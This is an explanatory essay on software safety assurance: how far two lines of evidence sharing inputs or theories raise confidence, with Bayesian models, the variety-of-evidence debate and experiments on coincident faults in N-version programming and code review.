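A check that found only about 12% of the errors would be as useful as the third analysis with the same data. If c were very small, the third analysis would be more useful. The best choice in the table is an item that doesn't use the shared data, but this may be hard to find. For instance, any further evidence about the omission claim needs a pressure limit from somewhere.

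A check on the data can be much simpler than the methods that use it. CrowdStrike had a validator, automated tests, a stress test and several successful releases, none of which revealed that the program supplied one input too few. The first remedy in its report was to make the build tool check the number of inputs at compile time. The company developed this check on the day of the crashes and also used it to confirm that no other type of rule had the same problem.

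Redrawing the call graph with a second tool may not be a strong check. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski compared the automatic graph of asciinema with one drawn by hand. Both graphs showed the same 66 functions as unreachable, but the program executed 57 of them, so an assessor who relied on the agreement would usually have been wrong. Some of the agreement may have arisen because the people who drew the graph by hand deliberately excluded some kinds of call.

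Running the program gives a more reliable check. Any function that runs is reachable, so its absence from the graph's reachable set is a definite error. But the graph may still be incomplete if the run reveals no discrepancy. The developers of the trip program could record every jump between steps during the tests and compare the record with the graph. With only gradual pressure rises in the tests, they would find nothing wrong. The check would use the same readings as the tests, so it would have the same blind spot.

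*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) describes a way to reduce this dependence on test inputs. The researchers compared static call graphs from three Java tools with records of running programs, and examined 1,459 calls that the programs had made but the graphs lacked. The tools had not warned users about these omissions. The researchers traced many of them to particular weaknesses in the tools, then added warnings that appear when a tool encounters code it cannot handle. On programs not used to develop the warnings, these flagged between 74% and 92% of the omissions, without anyone having to run the programs.

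Their method also shows that evidence can share a starting point without harm. A language model suggested why a tool had missed a call. The researchers' system accepted the explanation only if a small test program reproduced the omission, a monitor detected the suspected pattern in the running program, and a warning placed in the tool's code appeared at the right point. All three checks started from the same explanation, yet a manual audit confirmed all 151 explanations that passed. The checks tested that shared explanation, whereas the path analysis of the trip program assumed the graph was correct.

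Someone could check the trip routine's graph by listing every operation that can raise an exception and confirming that the graph shows where the program goes next. With only five steps in the routine, this would take minutes. The Ariane analysts made such a list for a much larger program and still reached the wrong conclusion, because their check also relied on their beliefs about the flight.

### Tracing each item back to its inputs

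Before anyone can check shared data, they have to know that two items share it. One way to find out is to ask what people used to produce each item, then ask the same about each of those inputs. For the trip program, the first two steps might look like this:

| Item of evidence | What people used to produce it | Where that came from |
|---|---|---|
| Path analysis | Control flow graph | Graph tool, source code |
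| Path analysis | Pressure limit | Requirements |
| Test report | Installed program | Compiler, source code |
| Test report | Table of expected results | Requirements |
| Test report | Simulated pressures | Records of normal operation |
| Test report | Coverage figure | Control flow graph |

The graph is a direct input to the path analysis but is two steps back from the test report. A report that gives the coverage as 100% may not mention the graph, so a reader can easily miss the connection without asking how the testers calculated the percentage.

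Nobody can do this from memory on a large project. *Safety Evidence Traceability*, by Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, notes that a large system may require information about thousands of artefacts that could serve as evidence. An artefact here is any product of the work, such as a plan, a specification or a set of test results.

The Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* is one published format for such records. It lets developers record each artefact's version and date, the techniques, people, organisations and tools involved, and the relationships between artefacts. The developers of the trip program could enter the graph as an artefact, link it to the tool that drew it, and link both the path analysis and the coverage figure to it. A search for artefacts linked to both items would then find the graph, and comparing version numbers would show whether the analysts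 and testers had examined the installed program. The standard also allows an artefact to count against a claim, so a record of the program jumping from step 2 to step 5 could be included in the safety case as evidence that the graph is incomplete.

*Model-based assurance evidence management for safety–critical systems* describes a similar scheme, which specifies what to record about each artefact over its lifetime. A software tool called OpenCert implements the scheme, and practitioners validated the approach in 10 industrial case studies. This suggests that companies can keep such records. To find out whether the records also lead assessors to discover shared errors, someone would have to plant such errors and see who finds them.

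Almost any two items of evidence about the same program share some input, if only the source code, so a list of shared inputs can become long. The assessor can shorten it by asking how each input might be wrong and whether that error could hide the kind of failure the claim is about. The assessor can stop tracing inputs back on reaching something people can observe directly, such as the installed program or a measurement from the plant.

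Records of this kind list only the inputs that people used, so they cannot show an input that everyone left out. A trace of the Ariane evidence would have linked both the analysis and the tests to the navigation unit's specification, but it would have had no entry for the missing trajectory. To find the omission, someone would have had to read the specification and ask what it lacked.

The inquiry board recommended more than a list of documents. According to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the project was to identify every implicit assumption that the code and its justification documents made about values from the equipment, and to check these assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use. In the trip routine, step 2 assumes that no pressure rise will ever be too large for the variable, but this assumption appears in neither the graph nor the test report. A reviewer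 looking for such assumptions could ask the plant's engineers how fast the pressure can rise, and the testers could then include a surge of that size, whatever their coverage figure was.

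## How much confidence a second line of evidence adds

A second item of evidence may raise an assessor's confidence a great deal or hardly at all, even when it shares no faulty input with the first. The assessor can calculate the increase with Bayes' theorem, provided they can estimate how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

Suppose an assessor starts with even odds on the claim that the trip program never omits the signal. A path analysis has an 80% chance of coming back clean if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A clean result is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Suppose testing has the same chances of producing a clean report. If the two results are conditionally independent, a clean report multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

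Conditional independence means that once someone knows a stated fact, learning one result tells them nothing more about the other. Here the fact is whether the claim H is true, and the condition has two parts:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H).

A rerun of the same tests does not meet this condition at all. It will come out clean whenever the first run did, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

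Most real pairs are between these extremes. If the claim is false and the path analysis has missed the fault, the tests may be more likely than usual to miss it too. Suppose their chance of a clean result in that case is 50% instead of 20%. A clean result then multiplies the odds by only 80/50, or 1.6, and the assessor ends at odds of 6.4 to 1, or about 86%.

Stegenga and Menon prove that two favourable results that meet both parts of the condition always support a hypothesis more strongly together than either does alone. However, they point out that the extra support may be small. Investigators can also rarely be sure that the condition holds.

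### When 90% and 90% make 99%

Engineers often start from the confidence that each line of support gives, without working out likelihoods. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) treat confidence as the probability an assessor gives to a claim being true, and doubt as one minus that probability. They compare argument legs, each a line of support for a claim, made of evidence, assumptions and reasoning. They define two legs as independent if their doubts multiply, so two independent legs that each give 90% confidence give 99% together.

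Safety arguments with two legs of evidence are modelled on protection systems with two channels, either of which can shut down the plant. If each channel fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. But an assessor's confidence after seeing one leg also depends on their prior confidence, which has no equivalent in a channel's failure rate.

Suppose the assessor was already 80% confident, which is odds of 4 to 1. A leg that raises this to 90%, or 9 to 1, multiplies the odds by 2.25. Two such legs, if conditionally independent, raise the odds to 4 × 2.25 × 2.25, or 20.25 to 1, which is about 95% confidence. Multiplying the two 10% doubts together gives 99%, which is too high because it counts the original 80% twice.

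| Confidence before either leg | Confidence after one leg | Confidence after two conditionally independent legs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 80% | 90% | 95.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the last row, neither leg changes the assessor's confidence, so the two together don't either. The definitions give nearly the same result when the assessor starts close to even odds, but someone assessing a program from an experienced developer may start with much higher odds.

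Bloomfield and Littlewood doubted that the legs of real arguments would be independent, even by their own definition. An assessor who learns that the tests did not represent real operation may begin to doubt the formal specification too, because both mistakes could come from a poor understanding of the plant. They also cited Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, who found that physicists had been overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants, although many groups were checking one another's work.

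### Doubt that more testing cannot remove

Bloomfield and Littlewood's first leg supports a numerical claim, that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. A program that failed on exactly 1 in 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of surviving 4,603 demands, since 0.999 to the power 4,603 is about 0.01. They therefore take 4,603 demands without failure to support the claim with 99% confidence. (A calculation that begins by treating every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602, the number in some of the later papers.)

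The 99% holds only if the test demands represent those in real operation and are statistically independent of one another. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, add that the oracle must report a failure whenever one occurs, and only then. Let p be the probability that some such assumption is false, and let α be the doubt that the tests leave if all the assumptions are true. Bloomfield and Littlewood make the pessimistic assumption that the claim is false whenever an assumption is, which gives

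doubt ≤ α(1 − p) + p.

When α and p are both 0.01, the bound is 0.0199, so a 1% doubt about the assumptions roughly doubles the doubt about the claim.

Further testing reduces α but not p, because an oracle that misses a certain kind of failure in the first series of tests will also miss it in the second. After another 4,603 demands without failure, α would be 0.0001, but the bound would fall only to 0.0101.

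A doubt of one or two per cent can be much larger than the failure probability in the claim. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an assessor who has doubt x that the failure probability is below y. In the worst case, a system that misses the target fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand is as high as x + y − xy. For 99% confidence in 1 in 1,000, this is about 0.011, eleven times the figure in the claim. To guarantee 1 in 1,000 in this worst case, an assessor who claimed 1 in 10,000 would need 99.91% confidence in that claim. The worst case is extreme, but it explains why assessors care about small doubts.

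A second leg with different assumptions can reduce the part of the doubt that testing cannot. Bloomfield and Littlewood use a proof that the program has no faults, which assumes that the formal specification captures the engineering requirements. They treat the proof as conclusive if this assumption is true. The claim can then be false only if the specification is wrong, and in addition either the tests' own assumptions are false or the program was lucky in the tests:

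doubt ≤ α × P(only the proof's assumption is false) + P(both legs' assumptions are false).

If α is 0.1 and each leg's assumptions have a 10% chance of being false, the tests alone give at least 81% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if their assumptions fail independently. If the assumptions always fail together, the tests add nothing and confidence stays at the proof's 90%.

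The paper also calculates that two testing legs with the same probabilities together give only 89.1% confidence. This lower figure offers only limited support for the York view that evidence based on different theories is worth more, because the proof was already the stronger leg. In the model, a sound proof leaves no doubt about the claim. The figure also depends on Bloomfield and Littlewood's assumption that two sound testing legs justify no more confidence than one. If the claim is instead certain when both are sound, the figure rises to 97.2%, nearly as high as for the tests and the proof.

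Their formula for a single leg also fails to adjust p, the assessor's doubt about the assumptions, for the test results. Those results can change p, because an assessor would expect a long run without failure from a good program, but also from an oracle that cannot detect failures. Suppose the assessor initially treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and has a 1% doubt about whether the oracle can detect anything. After 4,602 clean results, that doubt should be about 98%, because hardly any program drawn from that range would survive so many demands. No engineer would start from that range, but the example shows that doubt about the assumptions can grow as favourable results accumulate.

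### A model of one proof and one series of tests

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) allow the evidence to change the assessor's beliefs about the assumptions. They build a six-variable Bayesian belief network for a claim that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000.

| Variable | What it stands for | What it depends on directly |
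|---|---|---|
| Z | Whether the specification is correct | Nothing else in the model |
| O | Whether the oracle is correct | Z |
| S | The program's true probability of failure on demand | Z |
| V | Whether the program passes verification against the specification | S and Z |
| T | Whether the program fails in testing | S and O |
| C | Whether the assessor accepts the claim | V and T |

The link from the specification to the oracle has the most effect on how the legs are related, because the specification and the oracle may contain the same mistake. The assessor therefore has to state the probabilities that both are correct, that both are wrong, and that only one is wrong.

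Littlewood and Wright study the case where verification succeeds and testing finds no failures. They assume that any program passes verification if the specification is wrong, and passes the tests if the oracle is wrong. Even with a correct specification, verification can pass an incorrect program or fail a correct one. They also assume that a program built to a wrong specification is likely to fail more often. For simplicity, they take the test inputs to be perfectly representative, which they admit is unrealistic.

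One of their calculations shows how much the connection matters. It assumes that the assessor sees a 20% chance that the specification is wrong, that the verification never errs when the specification is right, and that the program passes 4,602 test demands. If the oracle is always correct when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt about the claim is 0.00022. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the doubt is 0.098, more than 400 times as much. In both cases the legs are a mathematical proof and a series of tests, which would count as conceptually independent under the York definition.

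In the paper's most encouraging example, either leg alone leaves a doubt of about 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045. Littlewood and Wright call this example reasonably plausible and report in their abstract that the second leg reduces doubt to a third. They describe the association between a correct specification and a correct oracle as positive, with a covariance of 0.075, but the probabilities they list give −0.075. In their example, the oracle is correct in 71% of the cases where the specification is wrong and 38% of the cases where the specification is correct.

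One would expect the opposite association if testers took their expected results from the specification. The next table shows what the paper's formula gives for other associations, with the overall probability of being correct kept at 65% for the specification and 50% for the oracle.

| Association between correct specification and correct oracle | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after tests alone | Doubt after both |
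|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, as in the example | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| None | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.069 |
| Positive, of the same size | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.091 |

The second leg still helps in every row, but with a positive association it removes only about a quarter of the doubt. In another of the paper's examples, where the association is clearly positive, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and the chance that both are wrong is 10%, compared with 4% if they were independent. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074, and the two together leave 0.062. Adding verification to testing would therefore remove about a sixth of the doubt that testing leaves.

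### How a favourable result can lower confidence

Some of the results surprised Littlewood and Wright. In one example, an assessor is 99.6% confident that a program's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. The program then handles 17,921 test demands without failing, and the assessor's confidence falls to 66.8%.

The assessor's other beliefs explain the fall. If the specification is right, the assessor expects the program to meet the target but not to be perfect, with a typical failure probability of about 1 in 2,500. Such a program should fail about seven times in 17,921 demands. When no failures appear, the assessor's probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. In this example, a wrong oracle often goes with a wrong specification, and a wrong specification often goes with a bad program, so confidence in the program falls too.

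Each leg can also support the claim on its own while the two together support it less than one of them does alone. In the paper's example, the assessor's confidence changes as follows.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% |
| 10,006 demands without failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Adding a successful verification to the tests raises the doubt that the program meets its target from about 0.04% to 3.3%. Imagine a million programs in the proportions that the assessor's beliefs imply. About 782,000 pass the tests, and about 290 of these (0.04%) miss the target. Nearly all of the 290 have both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle, so the tests could not expose them.

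The verification then rejects almost all of the good programs, because most of them have a tiny chance of failing, and verification against a correct specification almost never passes an imperfect program. The bad programs pass because their specifications are wrong. About 8,800 programs remain, including the same 290 bad ones, so a program that has passed both checks is far more likely to be bad than one that has passed only the tests.

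Littlewood and Wright explain the result differently. The clean tests increase doubt about the oracle, which increases doubt about the specification, and this undermines the proof. Their figures show this effect, but it is small. The tests raise the doubt about the specification from 0.034% to 0.042%, and the verification then raises it to 3.7%.

The example depends on an assessor who is almost certain that the specification is correct, yet thinks that only about 1% of programs built to a correct specification are perfect. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold such beliefs, and they present their results as possibilities, not predictions. Some of the effect may also come from their pessimistic assumption that everything passes against a wrong specification.

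The effect depends on the second check being much stricter than the claim. If nearly every acceptable program would pass the check, a pass could not count much against the claim, because unacceptable programs could pass only slightly more often than acceptable ones. An assessor can therefore ask how often the second check would reject an acceptable program. Littlewood and Wright also searched for a case where favourable tests lower the confidence given by a favourable verification, and found none. For the stricter claim that the program never fails, they proved that no such case exists in their model.

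### The different ways a claim can be false

Littlewood and Wright's model treats the test result and the verification result as conditionally independent given the exact failure probability and whether the specification and the oracle are correct. They warn that the results need not be independent when the assessor knows only that the failure probability is above 1 in 1,000. Many different programs fit that description, so one result can indicate which kind the assessor probably has.

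Suppose, for example, that the claim is false and the program has one of two equally likely faults. The rare fault makes it fail on 1 demand in 500, and the gross fault makes it fail on 1 in 5. A static analysis has a 50% chance of missing the rare fault and a 10% chance of missing the gross one. A series of 500 tests has about a 37% chance of missing the rare fault and almost no chance of missing the gross one. Whichever fault is present, the two methods err independently.

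On average, the analysis misses a fault 30% of the time and the tests miss it about 18% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 5.5% chance that both miss. The true figure is 9.2%, because the two methods almost never both miss a fault unless it is the rare one. If the tests find nothing, any remaining fault is probably the rare one, which the analysis is also likely to miss. The methods share no data, people or theory, and the dependence comes entirely from some faults being harder to find than others.

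The second part of conditional independence, which covers the case where the claim is false, is therefore especially hard to satisfy. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach raised a similar objection to accounts of diverse evidence based on this condition. As Stegenga and Menon report it, if a hypothesis is false, many others could still explain the agreement, so one favourable result makes a second more likely. They accept the point but reply that support is still guaranteed to increase when the condition and the other requirements all hold.

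### When the same source is better than a new one

In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than similar evidence does. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) by comparing two favourable reports from one instrument with one favourable report from each of two instruments.

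In their model an instrument is either fully reliable or gives reports at random. Let r be the probability that it is reliable, and let a be the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a favourable report. When the reports concern the same prediction of the hypothesis, two instruments confirm it more strongly than one if

(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1/2.

Otherwise a single instrument does at least as well. In one of their examples, r and a are both 0.2, the hypothesis starts at 50%, and the predicted effect has a 90% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. Two favourable reports raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80% if they come from one instrument, but to only 77% if they come from two.

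A random instrument in this example gives an unfavourable report four times out of five, so two favourable reports from the same instrument suggest that it is working. Reports from two separate instruments provide less evidence about each. Dependence between results is not harmful in itself. Using one instrument instead of two makes two favourable reports more likely if the hypothesis is false, but it increases their probability by a larger factor if the hypothesis is true.

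This exception matters little for most safety evidence. An assessor mainly worries about a source that reports success when it should not, such as an oracle that cannot detect failures. If a bad source would give a favourable report more than half the time (a > 1/2), the inequality always holds, and two sources are better than one however unreliable they are.

Another of Bovens and Hartmann's exceptions fits safety evidence better. When a single instrument reports on two different predictions, the second favourable report can lower the probability of the hypothesis. Suppose the instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable and otherwise gives a favourable report 90% of the time. Each prediction has a 30% chance of being correct if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. If the hypothesis starts at 50%, the first favourable report raises its probability to 51.3%, and the second reduces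 it to 50.6%, because two reports of unlikely successes make the assessor more suspicious of the instrument. With a separate instrument for each prediction, the probability would rise to 52.6% after both reports. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second favourable report always raises the probability when the instruments are separate.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the assumption that unreliable sources behave randomly, because they may instead be systematically biased. If a bad instrument always gives the same answer, repeating the measurement does not help establish whether it is working. In Bovens and Hartmann's first example, two favourable reports from such an instrument would give 65%, the same as one report, while two instruments would still give 77%. Claveau found that the thesis holds again under this treatment of unreliability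 when full dependence is compared with full independence.

For software, a biased source is usually a better model than a random one, because a test script with the wrong expected value will produce the same wrong verdict when rerun, whereas a random instrument might not.

Claveau also objected that Bovens and Hartmann compared only full independence with full dependence. When sources can be partly independent, Claveau found that more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation. This result bears on mechanistically independent evidence because tests on a host and tests on a target share some sources of error but not all. The result is still disputed. Claveau's exceptions disappear under a different measure of partial independence, but related models have exceptions even when the sources are probably reliable.

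*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that an unreliable source gives completely irrelevant information in both Claveau's model and Bovens and Hartmann's, and it proposes a model that treats reliability and unreliability differently. The objection applies to safety evidence too. The tests of the trip program with gradually rising pressure could not reveal the missing path, but they would have exposed many other faults, so an assessor would be wrong either to trust them completely or to treat them as noise.

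### Ruling out rival explanations

These models disagree about how much variety helps partly because they define varied evidence differently. Schupbach's own account treats arguments from diverse evidence as explanatory reasoning. It starts from the ways a favourable result might have come about even though the hypothesis is false. A further result is usefully different if it can rule out one of these rival explanations.

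Stegenga and Menon describe how biologists in the 1950s and 1960s observed structures called mesosomes in bacteria, using both electron and light microscopes. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created these structures. Using a second kind of microscope did not rule out this explanation, because both kinds of evidence relied on the same preparation technique.

The other case is the 1944 discovery by Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty that DNA can transfer inherited traits between bacteria. They had six kinds of evidence, including chemical analysis, ultraviolet absorption and the effects of enzymes. Critics replied that all six came from the same purified material, which might have contained a trace of protein that was the real cause. Enzymes that break down protein had no effect, but the critics thought some protein might have been shielded from them. The conclusion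 turned out to be right, although the shared material had weakened the evidence for it.

Suppose a clean path analysis of the trip program has left the assessor 80% confident. Of the remaining 20 percentage points, the assessor assigns 15 to the control flow graph lacking a path taken in a sudden surge, and 5 to a mistake in the required pressure limit. Tests with gradual pressure rises would pass in either case, so a clean report would leave confidence at 80%. Tests with a sudden surge would reveal the missing path. If they came out clean, the assessor could eliminate the 15 points, leaving 80 of the remaining 85, and confidence would rise to 80/85, or 94%. Both test series rest on a different theory from the path analysis, but only the surge tests would increase the assessor's confidence.

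Bovens and Hartmann criticise an older approach of this kind, in which evidence is more varied the more competing hypotheses it can exclude. A recent tick bite and a characteristic rash are more useful for diagnosing Lyme disease than fever and vomiting, but Bovens and Hartmann doubt that this is because the first pair is more diverse. This is a fair objection to a definition of variety, but a safety assessor wants to know which evidence would separate a safe program from an unsafe one, whether or not "variety" is the right word for it.

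In practice, the approach is limited because someone has to think of the rival explanation first. Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest that when engineers know little about how an argument might fail, they may have to rely on diversity being useful in general. The York preference for different theories makes most sense in that situation. If the assessor can already name the most likely error, a test aimed at it may be more useful than an unfamiliar method, even if the existing evidence also comes from tests.

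## Whether different methods miss different faults

The York preference for evidence based on different theories rests on the assumption that methods based on different theories tend to miss different faults. Researchers can check this by applying the methods to programs with known faults and recording which faults each method misses. They can use a mathematical model to decide what to look for in the results. The model came from work on a related question, whether programs that separate teams write for the same job fail at the same time.

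### Hard inputs and hard faults

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the programs and uses the output that most of them give. Its advocates hoped that the programs would fail independently, so that a majority would almost never be wrong. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why independent failures are unlikely even if the teams never communicate.

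Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x) squared. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Suppose the average program fails on 1% of inputs. If each input causes 1% of programs to fail, the variance in difficulty across inputs is zero, and two programs fail together on 1 input in 10,000. Now suppose that 2% of inputs each cause half of the programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. The average program still fails on 1% of inputs, but two programs fail together on 1 input in 200, fifty times as often. Variance cannot be negative, so in this model two separately written programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly as often only if all inputs are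 equally hard.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different development methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may then be easy for the other, so two programs may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. They also showed that different decisions during development make different behaviour likely, which is similar to the reasoning behind the York ranking.

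Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to methods of finding faults in a single program. Each method has a difficulty function, which gives, for each possible fault, the chance that one application of the method misses it. Let A(i) and B(i) be the difficulty functions of two methods, and let pᵢ be the chance that a randomly chosen fault is fault i. Littlewood and colleagues assume that, for any particular fault, one method's success or failure does not affect the other's. Both then miss fault i with probability A(i)B(i), and averaging over all faults gives

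P(both miss) = Σ pᵢ A(i) B(i) = mean(A) × mean(B) + Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for one method to find tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for it. If it is positive, multiplying the two methods' average miss rates underestimates the chance that both miss a fault.

The assumption about particular faults fails if both methods rely on the same faulty base data, and the formula then understates the danger.

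### Two types of fault

Suppose half of all faults are everyday faults, which appear on common inputs, and half are rare-path faults, which appear only after an unusual sequence of events. Testing and static analysis miss them at these rates:

| Method | Everyday faults missed | Rare-path faults missed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Static analysis | 50% | 10% | 30% |

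The faults that escape both methods make up 10% × 50%, or 5%, of each type, and so 5% of all faults. If the methods were independent, 30% × 30%, or 9%, would escape both. The covariance is the difference, −4 percentage points.

Testing twice is much less effective than combining testing with static analysis. After two separate series of tests, 1% of the everyday faults and 25% of the rare-path faults remain undetected, an average of 13%. The first series leaves five rare-path faults for every everyday fault, and a second series is likely to miss the rare-path faults too, while static analysis is likely to find them.

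Now suppose that static analysis has the same difficulty function as testing, missing 10% of everyday faults and 50% of rare-path faults. Together, the two methods then miss 13% of faults, the same as two series of tests, so the difference between their underlying theories no longer helps.

Two methods of the same kind can also miss different faults. Littlewood and colleagues compare operational testing, where inputs occur as often as in real use, with tests aimed at places where the designers suspect faults. The two have different difficulty functions. If the targeted tests missed 50% of everyday faults and 10% of rare-path faults, the two kinds of testing together would miss 5%. They would be as effective as the best pair in the example, even though they would be only mechanistically independent.

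A little algebra shows how far a mixture of methods can be relied on. For any two methods in the model,

P(A and B both miss) = ½ [P(A misses twice) + P(B misses twice)] − ½ × mean of (A − B)².

The last term measures how much the difficulty functions differ. It is subtracted and never negative, so using each method once is never worse than the average of using A twice and using B twice. If those two options are equally good, using each method once is at least as good as either. Littlewood and colleagues prove this and show that, with more methods and similar conditions of equality, it is best to use every available method and spread the effort as evenly as possible.

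Real methods are seldom equally good, and a weak method can be a poor choice for the second check even if it does better on the faults that the first finds harder. Suppose a strong method misses 10% of everyday faults and 20% of rare-path faults, a weak one misses 90% and 60%, and the two types of fault are equally common. The covariance is negative because each method does better on the type that is harder for the other. But applying the strong method twice leaves 2.5% of faults, while applying each method once leaves 10.5%. The two-item rule would still reject two applications of the strong method if both used the same theory.

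The result also depends on whether all faults count equally. Littlewood and colleagues distinguish finding faults from improving reliability, because some faults cause far more failures than others. If everyday faults cause 90% of failures in the two-type example, testing twice leaves 3.4% of the original failure probability and the mixed pair leaves 5%. Testing twice would then better support a claim that the failure rate is low, but if the two types are equally likely, the mixed pair would better support a claim that the program has no fault of either type.

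### Programs that separate people wrote

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. They checked the outputs against those of another program, which had already gone through several million tests.

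Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed on the same input, about ten times the roughly 127 cases that independence would predict from their individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some programs from different universities failed on many of the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them. The Californian program failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.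 Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain them.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the student programmers had worked casually, that the programs were too small to allow much diversity, and that the testing was inadequate. They said a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages, in which only one identical pair appeared among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

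Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They said the critics' study had not tested for independence, and that its specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than their own specification did. A later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, run by a group that included one of the critics, tested for independence and rejected it.

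The criticism of the experiment's scale still has some force. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other programs and that it concerned small components, not large systems. But nobody in the exchange produced data showing that a stricter process makes failures independent. A stricter process might remove many faults and leave the remaining ones just as likely to coincide.

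The experiment also shows that adding programs can help even when their failures are dependent. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority of three programs failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the majority would have been expected to fail on about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, similarly find clear evidence in the wider literature that diversity can be expected to improve reliability somewhat, but no agreement about how much.

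For safety evidence, these results bear mainly on independence of people. The experimenters did not try to make the students use different methods, so they did not test conceptual independence. The results also bear directly on back-to-back testing, in which testers run two programs on the same inputs and accept any output on which the programs agree. A mistake that both programmers made can then pass as a correct result. Agreement hides a coincident failure only when the wrong outputs match, so the count of 1,255 coincident failures is an upper limit on how many it could have hidden.

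Cost used to limit the number of versions. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that large language models have made programs much cheaper to produce and that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program written to one specification. Eckhardt and Lee's argument still applies. If one model writes all the versions, θ(x) is the proportion of its programs that fail on input x, and producing more versions does not reduce the variance of θ.

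### Checkers and testers of railway signalling

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated their model with an experiment on two simulated railway signalling programs. Psychologists had recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code by reading it and half to test it. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Each program contained eight faults taken from real signalling projects, and either method could in principle find every one.

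Some faults were much harder for one group to find than for the other. In the second program, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 28% of testers and 81% of checkers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues used such figures to calculate what proportion of the faults two people would both miss.

| Program | Two checkers | Two testers | One checker and one tester | One of each, if independent |
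|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Second | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |
| Both programs | 24.4% | 30.6% | 18.9% | 20.6% |

In every row, one checker and one tester do better than two people using the same method, even for the first program, where the covariance is slightly positive. Nobody in the experiment worked in pairs, so the figures are predictions from individual miss rates. They assume that two students working separately miss a given fault independently, which seems reasonable.

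The evidence that the two methods miss the same fault less often than independent methods would is much weaker. Across both programs, the correlation between their miss rates is about −0.25, which could easily arise by chance with only 16 faults. The sign of the correlation also differs between the programs. A safety case that multiplied the miss rates for checking and testing would have been slightly optimistic for the first program and pessimistic for the second.

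The psychologists had also divided the faults into two classes. Four of the 16 involved a rule for translating a train's route across the track into a label that the computer could read. Checkers missed these about 70% of the time and testers about 29%. For the other 12, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%. This may be because a checker has to apply the same awkward rule as the programmer and may make the same mistake, whereas a tester can notice the wrong behaviour without applying the rule.

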